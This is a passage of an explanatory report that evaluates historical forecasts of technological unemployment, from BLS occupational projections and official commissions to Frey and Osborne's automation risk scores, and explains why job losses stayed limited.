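Fewer than half the occupations could be compared for 1975 because the Census Bureau had changed its definitions in 1970. Rosenthal thought such changes made the projections look worse than they were, since some of the errors came from mismatched definitions. But technology may well have altered the occupations that needed new definitions, in which case the comparison excludes the ones that were hardest to forecast.

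BLS economists also reran the 1975 calculation using each industry's actual employment, but on average this made the occupational figures no more accurate. The staffing patterns, which BLS had mostly projected from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, were too inaccurate for correct industry figures to help. The weakest part of the projections was therefore the part that dealt with how technology changes the mix of workers.

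The pattern is clearest in the BLS projections for 1980. In *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, Carey and Kasunic found that employment had grown in 46 of the 64 occupations they could check and fallen in 18. BLS got the direction right for 44 of the 46 growing occupations but only six of the 18 shrinking ones. Overall, it was right for 50 of the 64 (78%), while predicting growth for every occupation would have been right for 46 (72%).

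Carey and Kasunic wrote that BLS had underestimated or missed every decline, but their figures show that it projected one exactly, the fall in compositors and typesetters from 175,000 to 165,000. Its other misses were large. BLS expected the number of telephone operators to grow slowly and overestimated it by 181,000, because telephone companies cut operators' share of their staff faster than BLS had foreseen. Through its career guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, BLS had given this forecast to young people choosing a job.

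The review also found a mistake in the broad groups. Rosenthal reported that BLS had always projected the right direction for major groups, but he counted operatives and laborers together. When they are counted separately, BLS projected the wrong direction for both between 1970 and 1980. It expected operatives to increase from 13.9 million to 15.4 million, but the number fell to 13.8 million. It expected laborers to decline slightly, but they increased by about 20%. In 1979, after four years of recovery, there were still only 14.5 million operatives, fewer than the commission had expected for 1975, so the recession cannot fully explain that miss.

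BLS also underestimated fast growth. Its projections were too low for all 15 of the fastest-growing occupations, and employment of cashiers, whose work some people expected a "cashless society" to eliminate, exceeded its projection by 444,000. This is partly a statistical effect, because cautious projections will look too low for the occupations that grew most and too high for those that shrank most when someone selects the extremes afterward. But such caution should also produce a fair number of false alarms about jobs that later grow, and BLS produced only two.

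Rosenthal's simpler explanation was that there seemed to be "a reluctance to project employment declines". For 1984 to 1995, BLS projected declines in only 39 of 500 occupations.

Simple trend lines did about as well as the official BLS method for 1980. Extending each occupation's past trend in a straight line was more accurate than the BLS forecast in 46 of the 64 occupations. But a few trend lines missed by so much that their average error, weighted by occupation size, was 15.1%, compared with 14.1% for BLS. For 1975, BLS had done better than the trend lines, with an unweighted average error of 20.8% compared with 26.2%.

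### Have the projections improved?

BLS projections did not become more accurate between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, according to Rosenthal, even though BLS had better data and more elaborate models. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, found that in the projections it published in 1981, BLS expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to supply 28% of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. By 1989 they had supplied 52%. BLS also expected the number of machine operators to rise by 14%, but it fell by 10%.

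Bishop and Carter then extended past trends in each group's share of employment, which cut the average error for major groups from 13.3% to 6.5%. The comparison slightly favors their method, because their projections started from 1980 and BLS's from 1978, though they used only data available when BLS published. Neither their method nor BLS predicted the slowdown in clerical jobs that followed the arrival of the personal computer. Businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so there was no trend to extend. Extending trends can help correct forecasts that understate changes already under way, but it can't predict the effects of a technology that has barely reached the workplace.

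Evaluations of the next rounds of projections reached much the same conclusion. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) acknowledged in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* that BLS had correctly expected typists to decline by 1995 but underestimated by how much. Stekler and Thomas (2005) judged in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* that the projections were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation.

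There have been some signs of progress since then. BLS changed its procedures after these reviews, and for 1996 to 2006 it projected declines in 125 occupations. Atalay found that the projections explained 16.3% of the variation in growth between occupations for 2000 to 2010 and 25.6% for 2010 to 2019. Two decades are too few to establish a trend, and about three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained in the second decade. In 2010 BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

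Atalay also tested well-known scores by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimate how likely each occupation was to be automated. Alone, the scores explained 18.5% of the variation, less than the BLS projections did. Added to those projections, the scores explained a further 8.3%, so BLS had left out some useful information about automation.

A measure like Atalay's gives credit for getting the pattern right even if every projected change is too small. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, examined the size of the changes and concluded that BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. This suggests that BLS forecasts are still as cautious as earlier ones were. BLS still adjusts its projections for new technology "conservatively, where there is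 convincing evidence for a change", but it now publishes a new set every year, so it can correct mistakes sooner. The direction of a decline in its current projections is probably worth taking seriously, though the projected size is more likely to be too small than too large.

### Did 1975 test the commission's main claim?

The commission wrote that if unemployment crept upward again, it would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change." Nine years later, in a recession, unemployment was 8.5%, the highest since the Depression. The commission had claimed both that technology would not be to blame and that better policy could have prevented the rise, and the recession does not test the two claims in the same way.

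The evidence mostly supports the commission on technology. Output per hour, its main measure of technological change, grew more slowly than it had expected. Unemployment also rose too quickly for automation to be a likely cause, from 4.9% in 1973 to 8.5% in 1975. A study for the commission had found that new industrial methods took an average of 14 years to get from invention to first use, and then another one to 15 years to reach half the firms in an industry.

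A slowdown in productivity growth can hide a good deal of displacement, because displaced factory workers who take less productive service jobs pull down average productivity. But those workers have jobs, and the commission's claim was about unemployment. A stronger objection is that unemployment did not return to its 1973 level by the end of the decade, despite four years of uninterrupted growth. The same failure to recover fully had alarmed Congress after the Korean War. Since productivity was growing slowly and millions more women were looking for work than anyone had projected, automation is not the obvious explanation, though the figures do not rule out a small role for it.

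The claim about policy is much harder to judge. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and consumer prices rose by 11% in 1974 and 9% in 1975. The government could have reduced unemployment by spending more, but that would probably have raised inflation further. The commission had divided the possible causes of unemployment into technology and policy, and an oil shock is neither. Its members said in 1966 that tolerating unnecessary unemployment was not an acceptable way to hold down prices, so they might well have called the unemployment of 1975 a policy failure. Someone who thought inflation was the greater danger could disagree with them while accepting all the same facts about the recession.

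The commission also did not say in advance what evidence would count against its claim. However high unemployment went, defenders could reply that demand should have been higher. The commission could have specified, for example, that the claim would be in doubt if unemployment stayed high while productivity surged and employers could not fill their vacancies. That combination did not occur in the 1970s. The forecast depended on strong demand, which was absent in 1975, so the recession could not show whether strong demand would have been enough.

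## What did other official panels and forecasters predict, and what happened?

Between the 1930s and 2016, official panels usually predicted that machines would displace particular workers without causing lasting mass unemployment. Most frightening estimates came from books, magazines, union officials and individual researchers. The panels were mostly right, but California's automation commission raised a false alarm in the 1960s, and unemployment in Britain and France rose steeply soon after official reports on the microchip.

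### The 1930s: the same output with fewer workers

Americans were worried about machines taking jobs even before the Depression began. In 1928 the Senate asked the Secretary of Labor to report on unemployment, and his Commissioner of Labor Statistics blamed new machines for a considerable part of it. He wrote of the workers affected, "Their jobs are gone." Fledderus and van Kleeck (1944) reprinted his comments in *Technology and Livelihood*, along with figures that help explain the alarm. American factories produced 26% more in 1923 than in 1919, with slightly fewer workers.

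The Depression had made technological unemployment much harder to measure by the time officials worked out how to study it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931) included a memorandum by the economist Ewan Clague on ways of studying technological unemployment. *The New Deal and its Current Significance* (1984) puts unemployment in 1933 at 24.9% of the labor force. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey argued in 1934 that productivity had begun to rise faster than production for the first time, so the economy was losing jobs outright. His arithmetic was sound, but he mistook a temporary condition for a fundamental change in the economy.

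The National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, looked further ahead in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). Time's *Whither Technology?* described the report as a 450,000-word treatise by a subcommittee under the sociologist William Ogburn. The subcommittee picked 13 inventions for planners to study at once, including the mechanical cotton picker, television, plastics, air conditioning and synthetic rubber. It also tried to estimate how much warning governments would get. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a syndicated newspaper account, 19 highly rated inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 took an average of 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, about 50 years in all.

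All 19 inventions in the sample had succeeded, so it could not be used to estimate how often promising inventions fail. Several of the 13 inventions on the list became enormous industries, but gasoline from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays instead of fields) never mattered much in the United States. The list did not include the electronic computer.

Ogburn's subcommittee was cautious about jobs. It held that "inventions create jobs as well as take them away", a phrase quoted in a 1937 magazine summary described in Old Magazine Articles' *Understanding Unemployment*. It gave no figure for future unemployment, but projected that even if industrial methods stayed unchanged, output would have to rise above its 1929 level to bring unemployment back down to that year's level, because the working population had grown.

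David Weintraub, who wrote the chapter on unemployment, ran a federal research project on the subject. He doubted that people displaced from farming, mining and manufacturing were the ones getting the new service jobs, since the work was so different. In *The Research Program of the National Research Project*, which described the project's plans, Kaplan (1937) warned against treating job loss as a mechanical result of new technology.

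The conditional projection turned out to be right. In April 1940 Weintraub and his colleague Corrington Gill testified before the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress had set up in 1938 to investigate monopoly. They reported that the country had produced almost as much in 1939 as in 1929, but unemployment had risen from about 2 million to between 10 and 11 million. Employers needed 2 to 3 million fewer people for the same output, and the labor force had grown by more than 6 million. So most of the increase in unemployment occurred because the economy had not grown while the population had. But productivity had a larger effect than these figures suggest, because shorter working weeks had spread the remaining work among more people.

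The Temporary National Economic Committee's technology hearings covered much the same topics as today's debate. The topics listed in its *Concentration of Economic Power* include the displacement of clerks by office machines, retraining, and whether the unemployment was "secular or technological", meaning a long-run tendency of the economy or a result of new methods. Lorwin and Blair (1941) wrote the committee's monograph on the subject, *Technology in Our Economy*. By then, weapons orders were already putting people back to work.

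In 1944 only a little over 1% of the American labor force was unemployed. Since the country had more machinery than in 1939, machines alone could not have made those 10 million people unemployable. But the labor market was not normal in 1944, because more than 11 million people were in the armed forces. The years after the war are a fairer test, and many people expected high unemployment then. In 1939 Time had joked that a war boom "threatened to abolish unemployment until peace brings the next depression." A Fortune round table (1939) had reported that, on optimistic estimates, the country could hope for only 92% to 95% of full employment. Unemployment was about 4% in the late 1940s and lower by the end of the Korean War.

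The best forecast of 1937 was about the mechanical cotton picker. Ogburn asked whether the South's surplus labor would flood northern and western cities, and whether governments would act in time. He warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic. Manufacturers began selling the machines in quantity after World War II, and by about 1970 machines picked nearly the whole crop. By then, millions of Black southerners had moved north and west. Economic historians still disagree about how many left because farm work had disappeared and how many left for higher city wages. Ogburn had identified the machine, the people it would affect and the places they would go, which gave officials far more to act on than a national unemployment figure would have. They had about 20 years to prepare, but in 1966 the US automation commission was still describing rural poverty that had moved to the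 cities.

### The 1960s: California's warning and the popular prophets

Technological unemployment largely dropped out of public debate after 1940, according to Econlib's account of a history by Amy Sue Bix. The mathematician Norbert Wiener revived the subject in a popular book in 1950. He compared the automatic machine to slave labor and predicted unemployment that would make the Depression "seem a pleasant joke", as quoted in The American Interest's review of the period's forecasts. He based this prediction on only a few industries, such as steel rolling and canning, that had already installed automatic controls.

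*Life* magazine made a similar argument in 1963. It photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, and quoted a union official who said that 60% of his members would lose their jobs without a shorter working week. The passage, which the Wilson Quarterly reprints, also gives the number of Milwaukee-Matics in the country as 180. If each had replaced 18 workers, together they would have eliminated 3,240 jobs in an economy with about 70 million. The official may have been right about his own factory, but his estimate could not support a national forecast.

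California's 1963 commission on automation, the main example of an official panel giving an alarming number, warned that unemployment in the state could reach 10%. Instead, payroll employment there grew by roughly a quarter over the next six years, as national spending rose and the Vietnam War brought orders to California's aircraft and electronics firms. The state's unemployment rate came close to 10% in 1975, but this was during a national recession that followed an oil shock, so it does not show that the forecast was right.

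Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was badly wrong about the date, but he forecast employment better than his critic Robert Heilbroner. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons. He thought families would find ways to spend much higher incomes, while Heilbroner doubted that people could want so much. Families did find ways to spend their higher incomes, though incomes grew more slowly than Simon expected.

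Optimists overestimated the pace of change too. The futurist Herman Kahn predicted in 1967 that Americans would soon have a four-day week and 13 weeks of vacation. Like the pessimists, he assumed that productivity would grow quickly and that people would want much less paid work as a result.

### Microchips in Britain, France and Australia

In 1978 cheap microprocessors prompted a new round of official inquiries. Britain's Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development urged industry to adopt the chips quickly, arguing that the greater danger to jobs was losing sales to foreign firms that used them first. A Department of Employment study group led by Jonathan Sleigh reached a similar view in *The Manpower Implications of Micro-electronic Technology* (1979). After looking at likely uses in particular industries, the group expected some jobs to disappear but found little reason to expect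 chips alone to cause mass unemployment.

The large forecasts of job losses came from outside government. In *The Collapse of Work* (1979), the union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman forecast that Britain would lose around five million jobs by about 2003. They estimated how many workers each industry could shed, and they expected services, which had absorbed former factory workers, to automate too.

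British unemployment rose from a little over 5% in 1979 to nearly 12% in 1984, when more than three million people were claiming unemployment benefits. Few economists blamed the microchip, although the rise seemed to confirm Jenkins and Sherman's forecast far ahead of schedule. Margaret Thatcher's government had raised interest rates as high as 17% to bring down inflation, and it raised taxes during the recession. High interest rates and North Sea oil pushed up the value of the pound, which made British exports expensive, and the world economy was slowing after a second oil shock. Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell, in *Unemployment in Britain* (1986), attributed most of the increase after 1979 to weak demand. Patrick Minford put more weight on unemployment benefits and union power.

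Economists also disagreed about why unemployment stayed high after output recovered. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that people who still had jobs bargained for wages that kept employers from hiring the unemployed. Others pointed out that people who had been out of work for years lost skills and contacts, and that employers were wary of hiring them.

The limited direct evidence on the chips supports the same conclusion. Jim Northcott and Petra Rogers surveyed British factories in the early 1980s and attributed only about 5% of the jobs lost in manufacturing to microelectronics. Managers may not always know why a job has gone, and the survey would not count jobs lost when a factory closed because its foreign rivals automated first. Even if the true share were several times larger, most of the losses would have had other causes.

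By 2003, about 28 million people in Britain had jobs, three million more than in 1979, so Jenkins and Sherman were wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. The official studies were right about the chips, but anyone who took their reassurance as a forecast of total unemployment would have been badly misled, because a panel that studies only technology gives no warning of a recession.

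The French report was more pessimistic. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing commissioned it from two senior civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, who published *L'informatisation de la société* in 1978. They examined individual sectors and concluded that computers could let banks and insurers do without up to 30% of their staff over ten years. Nora and Minc expected unemployment to rise in the short run because services had been creating most new jobs. They still wanted France to computerize because they thought its exports would suffer otherwise.

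French unemployment roughly doubled in the next decade, but that seems to be weak evidence for Nora and Minc's forecast. The losses were heaviest in manufacturing, and economists mostly blame the oil shock, the government's fight against inflation and labor costs that had risen faster than productivity. Bank employment did not fall by anything close to 30%. Computers did take over much of the routine processing of checks and accounts, but banks also expanded their business and kept staff to sell to and advise customers. Nora and Minc probably predicted what computers could do more accurately than how many people banks would employ.

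In Australia, a dispute over new telephone exchanges helped persuade the government to appoint a committee of inquiry under Rupert Myers, an engineer and university head. The committee reported in 1980 that technology was not a major cause of unemployment, and recommended special support for workers displaced by new machines. Unemployment rose from about 6% in 1980 to 10% in 1983, during a recession that followed a jump in wages and coincided with a severe drought. It fell back to about 6% by 1989. Computers spread through Australian offices throughout this period, so the recovery fits the committee's view better than the idea that computers were permanently putting people out of work.

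### The United States in the 1980s

The economist Wassily Leontief tried to estimate automation's total effect on employment. He had won the Nobel Prize for input-output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others and how many workers it needs per unit of output. Economists can change the entries to estimate how a new technology would affect the number of workers in every industry.

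Leontief and Faye Duchin applied the method to computers and robots in work they completed in 1984 and later published as *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*. One of their scenarios froze technology at its 1980 level, and another assumed rapid automation. They projected that producing the same goods in 2000 would take over 20 million fewer workers in the second scenario than in the first, a reduction of about 12%.

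The 20 million figure was the difference between two hypothetical economies, not a forecast of unemployment. Even the fast scenario required far more workers in 2000 than the country had employed in 1980. The model also assumed a fixed list of goods, so it could not show people spending the savings on something new. Leontief himself worried about who would receive the income, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites his concern at a 1983 symposium on technology and employment.

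Employment actually grew from 99 million in 1980 to 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was 4%. The model's occupational forecasts were more accurate. Its fast scenario projected that clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000, and the actual share in 2000 was about 14%. Leontief and Duchin therefore predicted the decline before it began later in the 1980s, but they expected it to be nearly twice as large as it was.

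In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, the main scientific advisory bodies in the United States, published *Technology and Employment*, edited by Cyert and Mowery (1987). The panel reviewed existing studies, productivity figures and surveys of displaced workers, but did not build a new model. The National Academies' *Findings* forecast that recent and prospective technological change would not significantly raise total unemployment, although individuals would face "painful and costly adjustments".

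Like the automation commission in 1966, the panel looked for a sudden acceleration in output per hour and found none. Output per hour had grown at well below its postwar average rate for a decade. New technologies also spread slowly, so their effects would arrive more gradually than those of an exchange-rate change. More than a million experienced workers a year had been displaced between 1979 and 1983, but the panel thought imports, the strong dollar and the federal budget deficit explained much of this. Like the British advisers, it thought American firms would lose more jobs by adopting technology too slowly than by adopting it quickly.

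The panel's main forecast was right. Unemployment was 6.2% in 1987, rose above 7% after the recession of 1990–91, and then fell to 4% in 2000, while computers and the internet spread through almost every industry. The panel advised readers to treat most forecasts of technology's effects on particular industries or occupations with "considerable skepticism". It also concluded that technology had not caused the growing inequality in household incomes, but many economists came to disagree, at least about wages.

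### What Frey and Osborne predicted

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, classed 47% of American employment as at high risk of computerization, which is the best-known number in the debate. The American Interest credits the study with helping to revive the pessimistic case.

Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations they felt sure they could label as automatable or not. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of them, given enough data.

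Frey and Osborne then chose nine measures from a federal database that scores occupations on the abilities they require. The measures covered things that were hard for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained an algorithm to relate these scores to the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of jobs.

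The 47% includes every worker in a high-scoring occupation, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs will be lost. If 100,000 people work in an occupation with a score of 0.75, all 100,000 count toward the total. The score is the algorithm's estimate of the chance that the occupation belongs with the ones the researchers had labeled automatable. It does not mean that 75,000 of those workers will lose their jobs.

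Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations that might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", but they gave no firm date. They predicted that most jobs in transportation, office support and production would be among the most vulnerable, along with many in sales and services, and that low-paid jobs would be more vulnerable than well-paid ones. They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, which would also depend on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance. The 47% was therefore not a forecast of job losses or unemployment, and the study left out any new jobs.

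These qualifications soon disappeared. The Roosevelt Institute's *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) was meant to reassure people, yet it cited the 47% as a warning about jobs at risk. It also cited a 2017 McKinsey report as claiming that a third of American workers would be displaced, though a third was the top of McKinsey's range. The American Interest gives the midpoint of the same forecast as 23% by 2030, and adds that McKinsey expected new jobs and changes of occupation to soften the effect greatly.

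### The lower estimates

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn answered Frey and Osborne in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They pointed out that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but in an international survey of adults, about three-quarters of these clerks did work that involved teamwork or face-to-face contact.

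Arntz and colleagues used the survey to estimate a risk for each worker instead of each occupation. They put only 9% of jobs in the United States above the 70% threshold, and the average for 21 countries was also 9%. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also at the OECD, used more detailed data on a larger group of countries and estimated the share at 14%. They expected another 32% of jobs to change substantially.

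Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate and Arntz and colleagues' 9% estimate rely on the same expert judgments about what computers could do. Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's scores to work out which tasks went with high risk, but they treated variety within an occupation differently. Averaging over many tasks also tends to pull extreme scores toward the middle. Because the estimates count jobs that score above 70%, a modest shift in the scores can move millions of jobs across that cutoff. Neither estimate deserves much confidence as a measure of how many jobs will disappear.

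In December 2016, President Barack Obama's advisers published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which presented both earlier estimates, 9% and 47%, as a range for the next decade or two. They also estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. They expected the burden to fall mostly on less educated and lower-paid workers, and proposed more education, training and support for people who lost their jobs.

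Unemployment fell from 4.7% when the advisers wrote to 3.5% in late 2019. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2 million in 2023. However, the advisers had mostly described what the technology might make possible. The change had not come by the early 2020s, but their "decade or two" runs to 2036, so it is too soon to rule it out.

### What happened to the jobs "at risk"?

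*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) compared the OECD's risk estimates with later changes in employment. Employment grew in all 21 countries studied between 2012 and 2019, by about 12% on average, and growth was no weaker in countries whose jobs had looked riskier in 2012. Within countries, though, employment grew by only 6% in the riskiest occupations, compared with 18% in the safest.

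The scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow more slowly, but most high-risk occupations did not shrink. Atalay's test of Frey and Osborne's scores on American data had similar results. Slow growth doesn't prove that automation was the cause, because many high-risk jobs were in manufacturing and office support, which had been declining for decades.

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined occupations that writers on robots and AI had often described as threatened. He compared their recent growth with their earlier trends. If a new wave of automation had begun, employment in these occupations should have started to fall, or to fall faster. He found little sign of this. Some were declining, but generally no faster than before, and others were still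 growing.

Both checks end before chatbots came into wide use and cover years when most economies were recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. Strong demand can hide displacement, just as a recession can exaggerate it. The checks are good evidence that mass job losses were not already under way in the 2010s, but they have little bearing on what later systems can do.

### Scoring the forecasts

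In the table, "direction" means whether the change went the way the forecaster predicted, and "size" and "timing" mean how close the predicted amount and date were. Several studies gave no number or date, or estimated only what machines could do. They cannot be wrong on those points, but they were less useful for planning.

| Forecast | Source | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Resources Committee, 1937: unemployment would stay above its 1929 level unless output passed its 1929 level | Official | Right | No figure | Right through 1939 |
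| National Resources Committee, 1937: the cotton picker could drive southern workers to the cities | Official | Right, though higher wages also drew them | No figure | No date; happened over about 30 years |
| Fortune round table, 1939: at least 5% to 8% unemployed | Magazine | Wrong | Too high | Wrong within five years |
| Temporary National Economic Committee, 1940–41: testimony that idle workers needed higher output | Official | Right | No figure | No date |
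| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than the Depression | Popular book | Wrong | Far too high | Wrong |
| California's commission, 1963: 10% unemployment | Official | Wrong | Too high | Wrong; a boom followed |
| Nora and Minc, 1978: banks and insurers could shed up to 30% of staff | Official | Wrong for banks in the first decade | Far too high | Wrong |
| British Department of Employment group, 1979: no mass unemployment from chips | Official | Right about chips; total unemployment doubled | No figure | Right about chips |
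| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979: around five million jobs lost | Union leaders' book | Wrong by 2003 | Wrong; jobs rose by three million | Seemed right in the early 1980s, for other reasons |
| Myers committee, 1980: technology not a major cause of unemployment | Official | Right | No figure | Right through the 1980s |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1984: clerical share of jobs down to 11.4% in a fast scenario | Academic | Right | Fall nearly twice the actual one | Fall had begun by 2000 but was smaller |
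| National Academies, 1987: no significant rise in total unemployment | Official | Right | About right | Right by 2000, after a recession |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of employment in high-risk occupations | Academic | Partly right; similar occupations grew more slowly | Not a forecast of job losses | Loose; a decade or two |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016: 9% of jobs at high risk | Study for the OECD | Not tested separately | Not a forecast of job losses | No date |
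| White House, 2016: 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs threatened or changed | Official | Not seen by 2023; truck drivers increased | Too early to judge | Window runs to 2036 |

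## Why did mass unemployment not follow, and what did reassuring forecasts miss?

Mass unemployment did not follow because machines usually took over some of a worker's tasks instead of the whole job, people bought more as goods became cheaper, new kinds of work appeared, and employers adopted most machines slowly. The official panels that expected no mass unemployment were mostly right about total employment, but they could not predict how badly the people who lost their jobs would do. Many earned less for years, and in some places employment stayed low for decades.

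### Most machines replaced tasks, not whole jobs

Most jobs combine many tasks, and most past machines could do only a few of them. According to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, the economist James Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving.

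A machine that does one of a worker's tasks can even increase demand for the worker, who then has more time for the others. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that fills in expense reports for academic economists. When a machine does nearly everything in a job, demand for the worker falls sharply, as it did for telephone operators. AT&T, which ran the American telephone network, introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the number of operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% within a decade of its introduction. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* as proof that machines can displace people quickly.

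Automating tasks in one occupation can also eliminate jobs in another. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) found that occupations that used computers had grown faster than others since 1980, but partly by taking over other occupations' work. For example, if managers type their own letters, a firm needs fewer typists.

### Cheaper products and the demand for labor

Automation can lower prices, and whether that saves jobs in an industry depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%.

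Suppose a machine halves the labor needed to make each unit of a product. The price falls by only 30%, because it also has to cover materials, rent and the machine itself. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

New employment ÷ old employment = 0.5 × 0.7^(−elasticity)

The 0.5 is the labor each unit now takes, compared with before, and the other term is the growth in sales.

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
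|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −40% |
| 1 | +43% | −29% |
| 2 | +104% | +2% |

Sales have to double to keep everyone employed, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.94. If the price fell further, a lower elasticity would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a model in which labor is the only cost, so halving the labor also halves the price, and the break-even elasticity is exactly 1.

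Bessen studied why employment in American cotton, steel and car making grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, and then fell. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Later, lower prices no longer increased cloth sales enough to offset the labor saved by rising productivity. The number of production workers making broadwoven cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s.

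His explanation is that people have many possible uses for cloth, some much more valuable to them than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy only a set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, and then curtains. Once they have nearly all the cloth they could use, a lower price makes little difference to how much they buy.

Rising incomes and a growing population also increased sales. But Bessen points out that consumption took off after particular inventions, such as the power loom in 1814 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, which suggests that falling prices mattered a great deal. Employment in car making peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles, which helped the economy as a whole because younger industries were hiring while older ones shrank.

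### Farming and bank tellers

American farming after World War II is a case of low elasticity, since people who already have enough to eat do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. According to figures from the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, farm productivity grew about four times as fast as output, which cut the hours of work needed on farms by about half between 1947 and 1964. The number of farm workers fell by less, about 42%, because each also worked fewer hours a year. To keep the whole 1947 workforce employed, farms would have had to sell more than two and a half times as much as they did that year. Federal limits on planting also held back output.

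Many people who left farming found work because other industries were growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe an earlier version of this shift. Between 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced farmhands, labor's share of the value added in farming fell from 33% to 17%. But production was moving into industry, where labor's share was higher. That share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new jobs.

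The automated teller machine (ATM) is the usual example of a machine that did not destroy jobs. The number of ATMs in the United States grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). Bessen attributes this to banks opening more branches because ATMs made them cheaper to run. According to his figures, repeated by the investment firm Finch Capital, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

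Those figures do not quite support the story. With 43% more branches and 13 tellers in each instead of 20, banks would have about 7% fewer urban tellers, so new urban branches alone cannot explain an increase. Banks also opened branches because states and Congress were lifting restrictions on where they could do so, not only because of ATMs. Demand for banking had been growing strongly before ATMs were common. Carey and Kasunic found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had underestimated the number of tellers in 1980 by more than 30%, because banks grew faster than it expected.

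Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035. ATMs did part of a teller's work, often at the branch, but banking apps give customers less reason to visit a branch.

A Vanguard economist argues in Fortune (2026) that ATMs threatened mid-career tellers in the 1980s far less than many forecasts suggested, because teller employment stayed broadly stable until 2010. That is true, but someone who became a teller at 25 in 1995 was only 40 when the long decline began.

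### New kinds of work

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate comes from comparing successive editions of the index that Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people report. The bureau added "airplane designer" in 1950, for example, and "mental-health counselor" in 1970. The new titles accounted for 74% of professional employment but only 46% of production employment.

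The 60% figure is probably too high. The bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5% of its workers held them. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues instead used workers' own descriptions of their jobs. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third. Some of the difference comes from their deliberate choice to count doubtful cases as old work. A new title also does not always mean a new activity, since people did nails for a living long before the bureau added "fingernail technician" in 2000.

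The 2024 study is more useful for explaining where new work comes from. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of what workers did and what they produced. Inventions that improved or extended an occupation's products led to new job titles and more employment, while inventions that did the workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. So replacement jobs in the occupations affected by automation have to come from other inventions or from higher demand, because automation does not create them by itself.

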